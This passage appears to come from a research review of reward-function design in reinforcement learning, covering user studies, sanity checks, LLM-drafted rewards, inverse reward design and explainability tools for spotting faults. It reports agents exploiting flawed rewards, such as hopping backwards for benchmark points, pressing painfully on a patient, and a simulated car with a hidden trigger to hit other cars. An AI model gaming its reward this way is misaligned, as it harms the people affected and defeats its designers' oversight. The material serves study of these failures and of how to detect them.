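The best policy under these rewards is to drink indefinitely and never eat, even though each number looks sensible on its own. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, while a trip to the food risks thirst and its penalties. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

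Participants usually worked by trial and error. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and in a separate survey 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. A designer who works like this may fit the reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. To measure it, they retrained agents on all the participants' reward functions with three standard algorithms. Of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded one that did much better with at least one of the three algorithms. In one case the discarded reward function scored 138,092 over the whole of training and the submitted one scored 1,031.

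This test is strict, since a result from just one of the three algorithms is enough to count against a participant. However, Booth and colleagues' computations support the same conclusion. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after learning from them, and the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (the correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). All these results come from one small grid world, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

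A designer who changes the reward function because a trained agent performs badly cannot tell whether the reward function or the learning was at fault. Running value iteration on a small version of the task shows which it was, provided the designer also tries inconvenient layouts. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of the learning method. A designer may also change the true reward function, but only when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task requires.

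### Eight checks for a reward function

Some errors are visible before anyone trains an agent. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, which apply to the courier as follows.

| Check | Question | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a method instead of an outcome? | +3 for each touch of the bench |
| Order of preference | Where people agree that one run is better, does it get the higher total? | The flower bed gets 16, the path 12 |
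| Risk | What chance of disaster makes trying no better than doing nothing? | With −50 for hitting a visitor, about one trip in five |
| Loopholes | Does unwanted behaviour earn more than the same run without it? | 48 laps add 48 points |
| Missing outcomes | Does something that matters have no term? | The flowers |
| Redundant outcomes | Do two terms measure the same thing? | One penalty for crossing the bed and another for broken stems |
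| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the numbers to improve a particular agent? | Changing the step cost until the robot behaves in one garden |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the whole problem? | No mention of the 100-step shift |

A reward function that fails one of the checks on shaping, preferences, risk or loopholes has a fault, while failing any of the other checks is a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping that rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten publications examined in detail used such shaping, and none of the eight described a separate true reward.

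Knox and colleagues checked how reward functions for driving rank a car that stays parked against one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They could estimate the total reward for both outcomes under nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total.

Muslimani and colleagues use a toy example in which a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving then has the same expected reward as parking if there is one crash for every five successful trips. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 55 km. To require a million kilometres per collision, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 1,000,000, which few people would choose by judging how bad a crash feels compared with a reward of 10.

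Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine published reward functions, one of which was for a racing game. Even under the strictest, a car's driving would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

Researchers use small crash penalties because an agent that still crashes often may learn from a large one that it should never move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The true reward function stays the same throughout, and the temporarily smaller penalty counts as shaping.

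The checks are less useful when nobody can think of the right runs to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, found no other comprehensive framework for validating reward functions. It also concluded that verifying by hand that a reward function encourages no unwanted behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as traffic.

### Reward functions drafted by language models

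Language models can now do much of the trial and error involved in writing a reward function. *Eureka* (2023) describes a method in which a language model writes reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each one, and the model revises the code based on the results. In simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one set and on 15 of 20 in another.

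*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under equal training budgets. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight reward functions, and the robots trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Because a single draft may fail completely, the method depends on training an agent on every draft and keeping the best. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights in the reward functions and seldom changed their structure.

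The comparison also tested 30 design choices for the loop. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the feedback and letting it see its last four attempts. Combining a few simple choices produced the two best methods overall. One of these used a vision-language model to judge from images whether the robot had completed the task, and never used the benchmark's score.

Every method of this kind selects by some measure of success, which people also have to write or choose. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how such a measure can reward the wrong behavior. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards and rocking in place. In a simulation of care work,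 a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The raters' judgements of whether the robot had done the task agreed well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on care tasks (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26). These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. Some failures, such as hopping backwards instead of walking, are still easy to see. But neither a person nor a vision model can see the force on the patient's arm in a video, so the paper recommends giving the judge such quantities directly. With a language model's help, the designer no longer has to write the formula but still has to list the outcomes and look at what the robot does.

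### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

People often find it easier to rank behaviours than to put numbers on them. Muslimani and colleagues turn this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a sample of behaviours, the reward function ranks the same sample by expected total, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

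P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

In the toy driving example, suppose a fourth option is a drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

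Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, given a ranking of 12 behaviours. Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their rating of the workload also fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale when they had the coefficient. The researchers presented the ranking as a domain expert's, but they had generated it from the task's true score. Real experts would be less consistent, and the time they need for ranking would be a drawback of the method.

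In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the total reward for each landing in pairs that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious with the coefficient, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The researchers therefore developed a method that learns the reward function directly from the comparisons.

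A high coefficient guarantees little about behaviours outside the sample. Suppose the householder ranks the courier's path first, the flower bed second and a robot left switched off last. A designer who has forgotten the flowers could match this ranking by changing the reward per step from −1 to +1. The path is then worth 28, the flower bed 24 and the idle robot 0, so the coefficient is 1. But the best plan under this reward function is to wander for most of the shift and deliver at the last moment. Adding one such run to the sample would expose the mistake, and Muslimani and colleagues advise sampling different kinds of behaviour.

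The coefficient also gives every pair equal weight. Twelve behaviours form 66 pairs, and a reward function that reverses only one pair scores 0.97, even if that pair is the two best behaviours. A designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the score. Some mistakes will still be missed because they appear only in situations the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent allow for such mistakes by treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

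## Treating the stated reward as evidence of what was meant

Suppose the courier's designer tested the robot only in yards without flower beds. The stated reward of +20 for a delivery and −1 per step worked well there, but a reward that also penalized crossing flowers would have worked equally well. A planner that takes the stated reward literally gives crossing flowers a penalty of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design, in which the planner instead uses the stated reward and the environment the designer wrote it for to infer what the designer wanted.

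### Inferring the true reward

The method makes one assumption about people, which is that designers tend to state rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own standards, in the environment they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to give each candidate for the true reward a probability:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The sign ∝ means that the planner computes the right-hand side for every candidate and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

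| Term | Meaning | The courier |
|---|---|---|
| w | A candidate for the true reward, with one weight per feature | +20 for delivery, −1 per step, and either 0 or −6 for crossing a flower bed |
| w̃ | The stated reward | +20 for delivery, −1 per step |
| M | The environment the designer had in mind | Yards without flower beds |
| P(w) | How probable w was before the designer stated anything | One half for each candidate |
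| φ̃ | What a robot following the stated reward does in M, as average feature counts | One delivery, a few steps, no beds crossed |
| w·φ̃ | The value of that behaviour if w is the true reward | The same for both candidates |
| β | How reliably the designer picks good rewards | At 0, the choice is random |
| Z(w) | The total of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have stated | The same for both candidates |

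Dividing by Z(w) compares the stated reward with its alternatives. Without this division, a candidate that put a high value on every behaviour would always look probable. In yards without flower beds, the two candidates give every possible behaviour the same value, so the probability of each stays at one half.

The result would be different if the designer had tested in the garden with the flower bed. Suppose the designer could state either the original reward, which leads to route A across the flowers, or one with a penalty, which leads to route B around them. If the true weight of the bed is 0, route A is worth 16 and route B is worth 12. If the weight is −6, route A is worth 10 and route B is still worth 12. At β = 1, a designer who doesn't mind about the flowers omits the penalty with probability e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e¹²), or 0.98. A designer who does mind omits it with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e¹²),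 or 0.12. Seeing the penalty omitted therefore lowers the probability that the flowers matter from 50% to 0.12/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 11%. With a less reliable designer (β = 0.5), it falls only to 23%.

Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample some of the alternatives, or pretend that the designer demonstrated the behaviour φ̃ a total of β times and apply a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates for the true reward need not come from the set of rewards the designer could have stated. This helps with the courier, whose designer never thought of flowers, but the candidates must still include the true reward or something close to it.

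Several test environments provide more evidence than one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment instead of having to find a single reward that works in all of them. A similar inference then combines these rewards.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

The inference leaves the courier with two equally probable rewards, and it still has to choose a route.

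| Route | Value if the bed's weight is 0 | Value if it is −6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the flowers | 16 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| B, around them | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A planner that maximises the average over the possible rewards takes route A. This is the same as planning with the average reward, which here has a penalty of 3 for crossing the bed, while the detour lowers the reward by 4. The robot would go around only if the chance that crossing carries a reward of −6 were above two thirds. The inference alone therefore doesn't protect the flowers. A cautious planner, which picks the route with the best worst case, takes route B.

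Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer's map had no lava, but the test maps were 5% lava, and the stated reward did not account for it. A planner that took the reward literally went through the lava, while the cautious planner reliably avoided it. In another version, certain squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and the cautious planner went to a square that registered as a target on both.

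A harder version gave the planner 50 raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. The cautious planner still avoided the lava when the stated reward was a simple function of those readings. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets and could mistake lava for a target. Because the researchers chose the stated rewards themselves or drew them at random, the experiments test the planning but not the assumption about how designers choose rewards.

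Caution can also stop the robot from working at all. Suppose the bed's weight may be 0 or −30 in the garden where the only route crosses the flowers. A delivery is then worth 1 on average but −14 at worst, so a cautious robot stays at the gate, even if the householder would rather lose the flowers than the parcel. Cautious planning also avoids good things that the designer left out of the reward, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

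How cautious the robot is depends partly on what counts as zero reward. Adding the same amount to every option's value under one candidate reward never changes which option has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case, because worst-case planning compares values across candidates. If the starting position counts as zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by setting the reward for the average behaviour in the designer's environment to zero. A robot in doubt then tries to do what it would have done there, which for the courier means delivering the parcel without crossing any beds. The researchers suspect this worked well because their test maps resembled the original map.

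### When the supervisor is wrong about the world

Inverse reward design allows for a designer who overlooks something, but it assumes that the designer knows how the environment works. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, consider supervisors with false beliefs. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and it can't act again after that. If the supervisor has mixed up the switches, any reward that seems right to them sends the robot to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that such a case has no single "true" reward to infer.

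That conclusion depends on what the supervisor can reward. In their model, rewards attach to actions. The robot cannot act in the end states, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there. But false beliefs also affect what people leave out of a reward. If the courier's designer believes a fence surrounds the flower bed, a penalty for crossing the bed seems pointless, so the designer may leave it out.

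Mechergui and Sreedharan's planner therefore infers the supervisor's expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states. For example, the robot should never visit the flower bed but should visit the front door at least sometimes. Under their definition, a reward is misspecified if at least one of its best policies violates an expectation in the real environment. This definition is broader than Rani and colleagues' because it includes rewards for which an unwanted behaviour ties with the desired one.

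Their algorithm needs two models, the robot's own and the supervisor's, and works as follows:

1. In the supervisor's model, find the best policies under the stated reward.
2. List the states that none of these policies visits as possibly forbidden, and the states that all of them visit as possibly wanted.
3. In the robot's model, look for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If one exists, use it.
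4. If none exists, ask the supervisor about the states that cause the conflict ("Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?"), update the lists and return to step 3. Stop if the confirmed requirements are impossible to meet.

The published formula for step 3 requires a visiting frequency of at least 0 for wanted states, so every policy satisfies it. A working version needs a small positive minimum.

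If the designer believes the fence is there, the path is the only way to the door in the designer's model. The algorithm lists the flower bed as possibly forbidden and the path as possibly wanted, and the robot takes route B without asking. If building work closes the path, the robot asks whether it has to avoid the flower bed.

The algorithm fails if the designer knows there is no fence but has never compared the routes. The best policy in the designer's model then crosses the flowers, so the algorithm infers that the designer expected this. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an extension for supervisors who reason imperfectly, in which a state is possibly forbidden if at least one reasonably good policy avoids it. The list of such states would include the flower bed if route B counts as good enough, but a longer list means more questions.

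They tested the basic algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, in which the supervisor's model was wrong about things like doors or obstacles. Depending on the type and size of the grid, the robot needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and less than four minutes of computing. An older question-based method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A modified form of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

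The last comparison isn't a fair test of inverse reward design, because the modified form left out the probabilities and the cautious planning. Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method broke no expectations, but this follows from its assumptions. The algorithm had an exact copy of the supervisor's model, and a program answered every question correctly.

It is unrealistic to know exactly what a supervisor believes, so *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) starts from a set of models that the person might have. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expects to walk past certain landmarks and doesn't know that the city has a metro. The planner looks for states that the person considers unavoidable, such as crossing the river, because nobody would mention these. It then chooses its questions to minimize the expected number it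 has to ask. On 8×8 grids it needed about 3 questions, compared with about 12 when asking about every such state, although one of the four environments showed no gain. The preparation took about five minutes, and the study again used a simulated person.

Experimental evidence supports the premise that people's beliefs about an agent affect what they ask of it. The experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) changed what participants believed about an agent's abilities, and their preferences between its behaviours changed as a result. For example, a risky short route may be best for an agent that never slips but a poor choice for a clumsy one.

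### Errors in the model of the person

Both methods need a model of how people choose what to say, and that model may be wrong. Inverse reward design, for instance, assumes the stated reward produces good behaviour where the designer tested it. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, one participant's reward made it optimal for the agent to drink forever and never eat. A planner that relied on inverse reward design's assumption would infer that the designer intended this behaviour.

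*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits and buys the flashy one, a robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people to be roughly rational harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself. A planner that knows a person is short-sighted can allow for that when it infers the reward.

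No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much its errors affect the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. Their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the planner observed. Under a further condition, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average error in the model. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a person's actions falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best fit. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

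They also collected demonstrations from ten people who steered a simulated lunar lander and tended to misjudge gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the planner's model moved from an ideal pilot towards these people's actual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the study did not test the mistakes people make when writing a reward, which differ from those they make when steering a lander.

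### What a question is worth

A planner that is unsure about the reward can ask the user, but a specific question is more likely to help than an open one. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a user who asks a household robot for tea and expects it to use good tea leaves. Asking whether the user wants anything else is unlikely to help, because people leave out what they take for granted, such as the fact that tea needs water. But the user can say whether a particular fact matters, such as the quality of the leaves.

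Each question also takes up the supervisor's time. In the courier's case, we can calculate how much an answer is worth. If the robot learns that the flowers don't matter, it takes route A for 16 points, and if it learns that they do, it takes route B for 12. Each answer has a chance of one half, so asking is worth 14 on average, while the best route without asking is worth 13. A robot that maximises the average should therefore ask only if the burden on the householder is less than one point, the same as one step. By the worst-case standard, asking gains nothing, because the worst outcome is 12 either way, so a purely cautious planner would always go around the flowers and never find out whether it needs to.

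*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to requests in ordinary language. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. The agent asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, this method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

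When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the method asked fewer questions, since a correction also provides information. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt, and generally asked for less clarification when given more time to reason. The users in these tests were also simulated, and the method looks only one question ahead.

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot that learns by trial and error asks for help mainly when its learning stalls or gets worse. This saves the person's time, but it would not help the courier, which could learn to cross the flower bed without any setback. *AssistanceZero* (2025) treats the interaction as a game in which the assistant must plan for a shared reward that only the human knows. Earlier work of this kind handled about ten possible rewards, while *AssistanceZero* handles about 10⁴⁰⁰.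 An assistant that doesn't know the reward also has a reason to accept a stop command, since the command is evidence about the reward.

The easiest time to ask the designer may be before the robot goes into use. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* searches during development for environments in which the current reward might produce the wrong behaviour, and shows them to the designer. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. The courier's designer would need to see only one yard with a flower bed to notice the missing penalty, and the corrected reward would then apply in every other yard.

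## Checking the specification and the resulting policy before release

Suppose the designer has seen a yard with a flower bed and revised the courier's specification. Before anyone uses the robot, somebody has to read the specification and then examine the behaviour the planner produces from it. Reading takes little effort and can catch an error before any test run. But people miss many faults when they read rules for robots, so somebody still has to examine the behaviour even if the reader finds nothing wrong.

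### Reading the rules

Engineers often write rules for robots in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always or at some time. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits. It uses G for "at every step" and F for "at some step", each with a range of steps. A designer might give the courier this rule:

G[0,8](robot not in flower bed) ∧ F[0,30](parcel at front door)

The rule requires the robot to stay out of the flower bed from step 0 to step 8 and the parcel to be at the front door at some step up to 30. The designer chose 8 because the path takes eight steps. A reader who tries the path finds that it obeys the rule and delivers the parcel. But the robot could also wait at the gate for eight steps, drive across the flowers and arrive at step 12 without breaking the rule.

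In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people notice gaps like this. They showed 62 adults small maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with an STL rule for the blue team. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players. Each participant judged 30 cases, answering that the rule was valid (every plan that obeyed it would win), that it allowed plans that lose, or that no plan could satisfy it.

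The average accuracy was 45%. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only cause of their errors. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, though none had more than 49 symbols.

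For a release decision, the kind of error matters more than the average. Participants were right about valid rules more often than not, but they misjudged rules that allowed a loss more often than they judged them correctly. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants were only negligibly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The 13 who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or not.

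Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve on this by making people support their answers with example runs. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid in a simpler game, where a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red one. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning runs before calling a rule valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, the software rejected any run that broke the rule.

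| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant differences between the groups. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. They also don't show that Hurley and colleagues' participants read better than those in the earlier study, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

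Drawing runs probably failed to help because three winning runs don't show that every run wins. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly accepted a faulty rule were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it than people who rejected it were. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but did not find the runs that lose. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. A reader who did the same with the courier would ask how it could cross the flowers without breaking the rule and soon notice that the ban ends at step 8.

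### Letting software find the revealing case

Software can take over part of this search. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) studied how people misread temporal logic. A common mistake is to take "the motor is on until the robot reaches its destination" to mean that the motor then turns off, but the logical "until" allows it to keep running.

Their tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas, which a language model can draft from an English sentence. It looks for a sequence of events that one candidate permits and another forbids, and shows it to the person, who judges whether it is acceptable. These answers eliminate candidates until one or none is left. If none is left, the tool reports a problem. If one candidate banned the courier from the flowers up to step 8 and another up to step 30, the same method would show the designer a sequence in which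 the robot waits and then crosses between those steps.

People with almost no knowledge of temporal logic needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements, depending on the problem. This count measures effort and doesn't show whether they ended up with the right formula. The method also depends on the drafts including a good candidate. But it avoids asking people to approve a single rule, which Siu and colleagues also recommend avoiding because people tend to say yes.

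STL Debugger, a related tool, shows users examples of what their formulas permit. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations. The paper's authors found the tool useful even though they had a background in logic, but this is their own experience rather than the result of a user study.

### Why picking a video is easier

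People do much better when they only have to recognise the right behaviour. In the second part of their study, Rani and colleagues gave 15 new participants a correct goal or reward function and three videos, and asked which video matched it. Participants chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, a difference of one answer in 45. As in the writing task, most participants (87%) found goals easier.

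Someone checking the courier this way might see it take route A, take route B, or stay switched off. They would total the rewards for each, get 16, 12 and 0, and pick route A. The arithmetic is easy, and they don't have to think of the route across the flowers themselves because someone else already has.

A reader who has to decide whether every permitted behaviour succeeds must think of those behaviours unaided. If a robot has four possible moves at each step, there are 4³⁰ sequences of 30 moves, or about 10¹⁸. The reader doesn't need to examine each one, but can get the answer wrong by overlooking a single kind of run. One bad run is enough to prove a rule faulty, so proving it sound requires an argument that covers every run. The experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and notation, so the gap between 93% and 45% does not measure this difference alone.

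Some faults don't show up in the reward function, so reading it is not enough for a release decision. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a grid in which a large treasure is worth 10 and a small one 1. These rewards are sensible, but the agent uses a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure two steps further away than a small one is then worth only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 times as much to the agent, which therefore chooses the small one.

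### Asking about one decision

A supervisor who sees the courier cross the flowers will probably ask why it didn't go round them. Questions about why an agent did one thing rather than another are called contrastive. A planner can answer this one by planning again with the supervisor's alternative as a restriction, then comparing the new plan with the original.

Under the original reward function, the unrestricted plan is worth 16. Adding the restriction "stay out of the flower bed" produces route B, which is worth 12 because the detour takes four more steps and earns nothing for them. From this, the designer can tell that the reward function has no term for the flowers.

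The result depends on how the software translates the question. Suppose the supervisor asks, "Why not go by the bench?" and the software requires only that the first step lead there. From the bench, the planner's best option is to turn back and cross the flowers, which takes six steps in all and is worth 14. The supervisor meant the path, so the explanation covers a different plan from the one they asked about.

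Reward decomposition shows which terms of the reward function lie behind a decision. It uses the Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that learn a separate Q-value for each component c of the reward function and choose the action with the highest sum:

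Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For the courier at the gate, the components are as follows.

| First step | Delivery | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the flower bed | 20 | −4 | 16 |
| Towards the bench | 20 | −6 | 14 |

The second row has −6 instead of −8 on the assumption that the robot will turn back, as in the question about the bench. The table shows that the robot is saving steps. However, it has no column for flowers, and no decomposition can show a term that the designer left out, so the supervisor has to notice that the column is missing.

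A designer who wrongly believes there is a fence around the flower bed will think route A is impossible, so comparing step costs will not help. Model reconciliation handles this case by comparing the planner's model with the designer's and finding the smallest correction that would make the plan the best one in the designer's model too. Here, the software would explain that there is no fence.

This assumes that the planner's model is correct. If the fence exists and the robot's map is out of date, the explanation is still useful, because the designer can check for the fence and correct the map. A supervisor should therefore treat the explanation as a claim to check. Like Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm, the method also needs a model of what the supervisor believes.

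### Summarising a whole policy

Questions about single decisions only help a supervisor who has seen something odd. To give an overview, a program called HIGHLIGHTS picks out the states in which the agent's choice matters most. In the driving simulation that Septon and colleagues used, it scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The researchers ran each trained agent 2,000 times and took the highest-scoring states from those runs. HIGHLIGHTS usually shows such states as short video clips.

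For the courier at the gate, the gap is only 16 − 14 = 2, because the Q-values don't account for the flowers. A moment when a wrong turn would lose the delivery would score far higher. A summary chosen this way may leave out the behaviour the designer forgot to penalise, so the supervisor should add clips of places that matter to people, whatever the Q-values are there.

Septon and colleagues tested both methods in the driving simulation and a version of Pac-Man. They trained agents with different priorities, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked participants to identify them. Participants saw either states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or the states the agent met most often, with or without decomposed rewards. Decomposition helped in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and less than decomposition did. Combining the two helped further when the agents' priorities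 were very similar.

The Pac-Man agents also show why a supervisor shouldn't infer an agent's priorities from the size of the rewards. A normal pill was worth 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost between 20 and 160, yet the agent trained on these rewards went mainly for normal pills because the maze is full of them.

Decomposition alone was less successful in an earlier experiment. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants understood the agent significantly better than the control group did only when they saw both decomposed rewards and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a decision.

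A summary of a team of agents has to cover how they work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a summary of the whole team with side-by-side graphs of the individual agents. People answered questions about coordination better with the team summary and took about the same time.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

A person can understand an agent in general without noticing that it has the wrong objective. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

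| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With the forecast, people did better than guessing mostly because of the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. They identified that agent half the time, but their accuracy on the other three was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents.

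Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When they were given the sentence naming the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. How easy or understandable they found an explanation did not correlate with how well they did. Asking reviewers whether they understood the agent is therefore a bad way to decide whether to release it.

Reviewers may do better if they can choose what to look at. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that searches recorded runs for clips matching a user's description of how the clip should start and end and what should happen in between. In one experiment, 13 graduate students looked for a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched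 HIGHLIGHTS clips.

| Tool | First guess (out of 3) | Final answer (out of 3) | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The students who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips started with better guesses and ended with worse ones. Three of the five dropped the correct trigger for a vaguer one, and several complained that they couldn't call up the cases they needed to test their ideas. The groups were too small for statistics, and a researcher sat with each student. But the result fits the experiments on reading rules, in which people also made mistakes because they didn't look for counterexamples.

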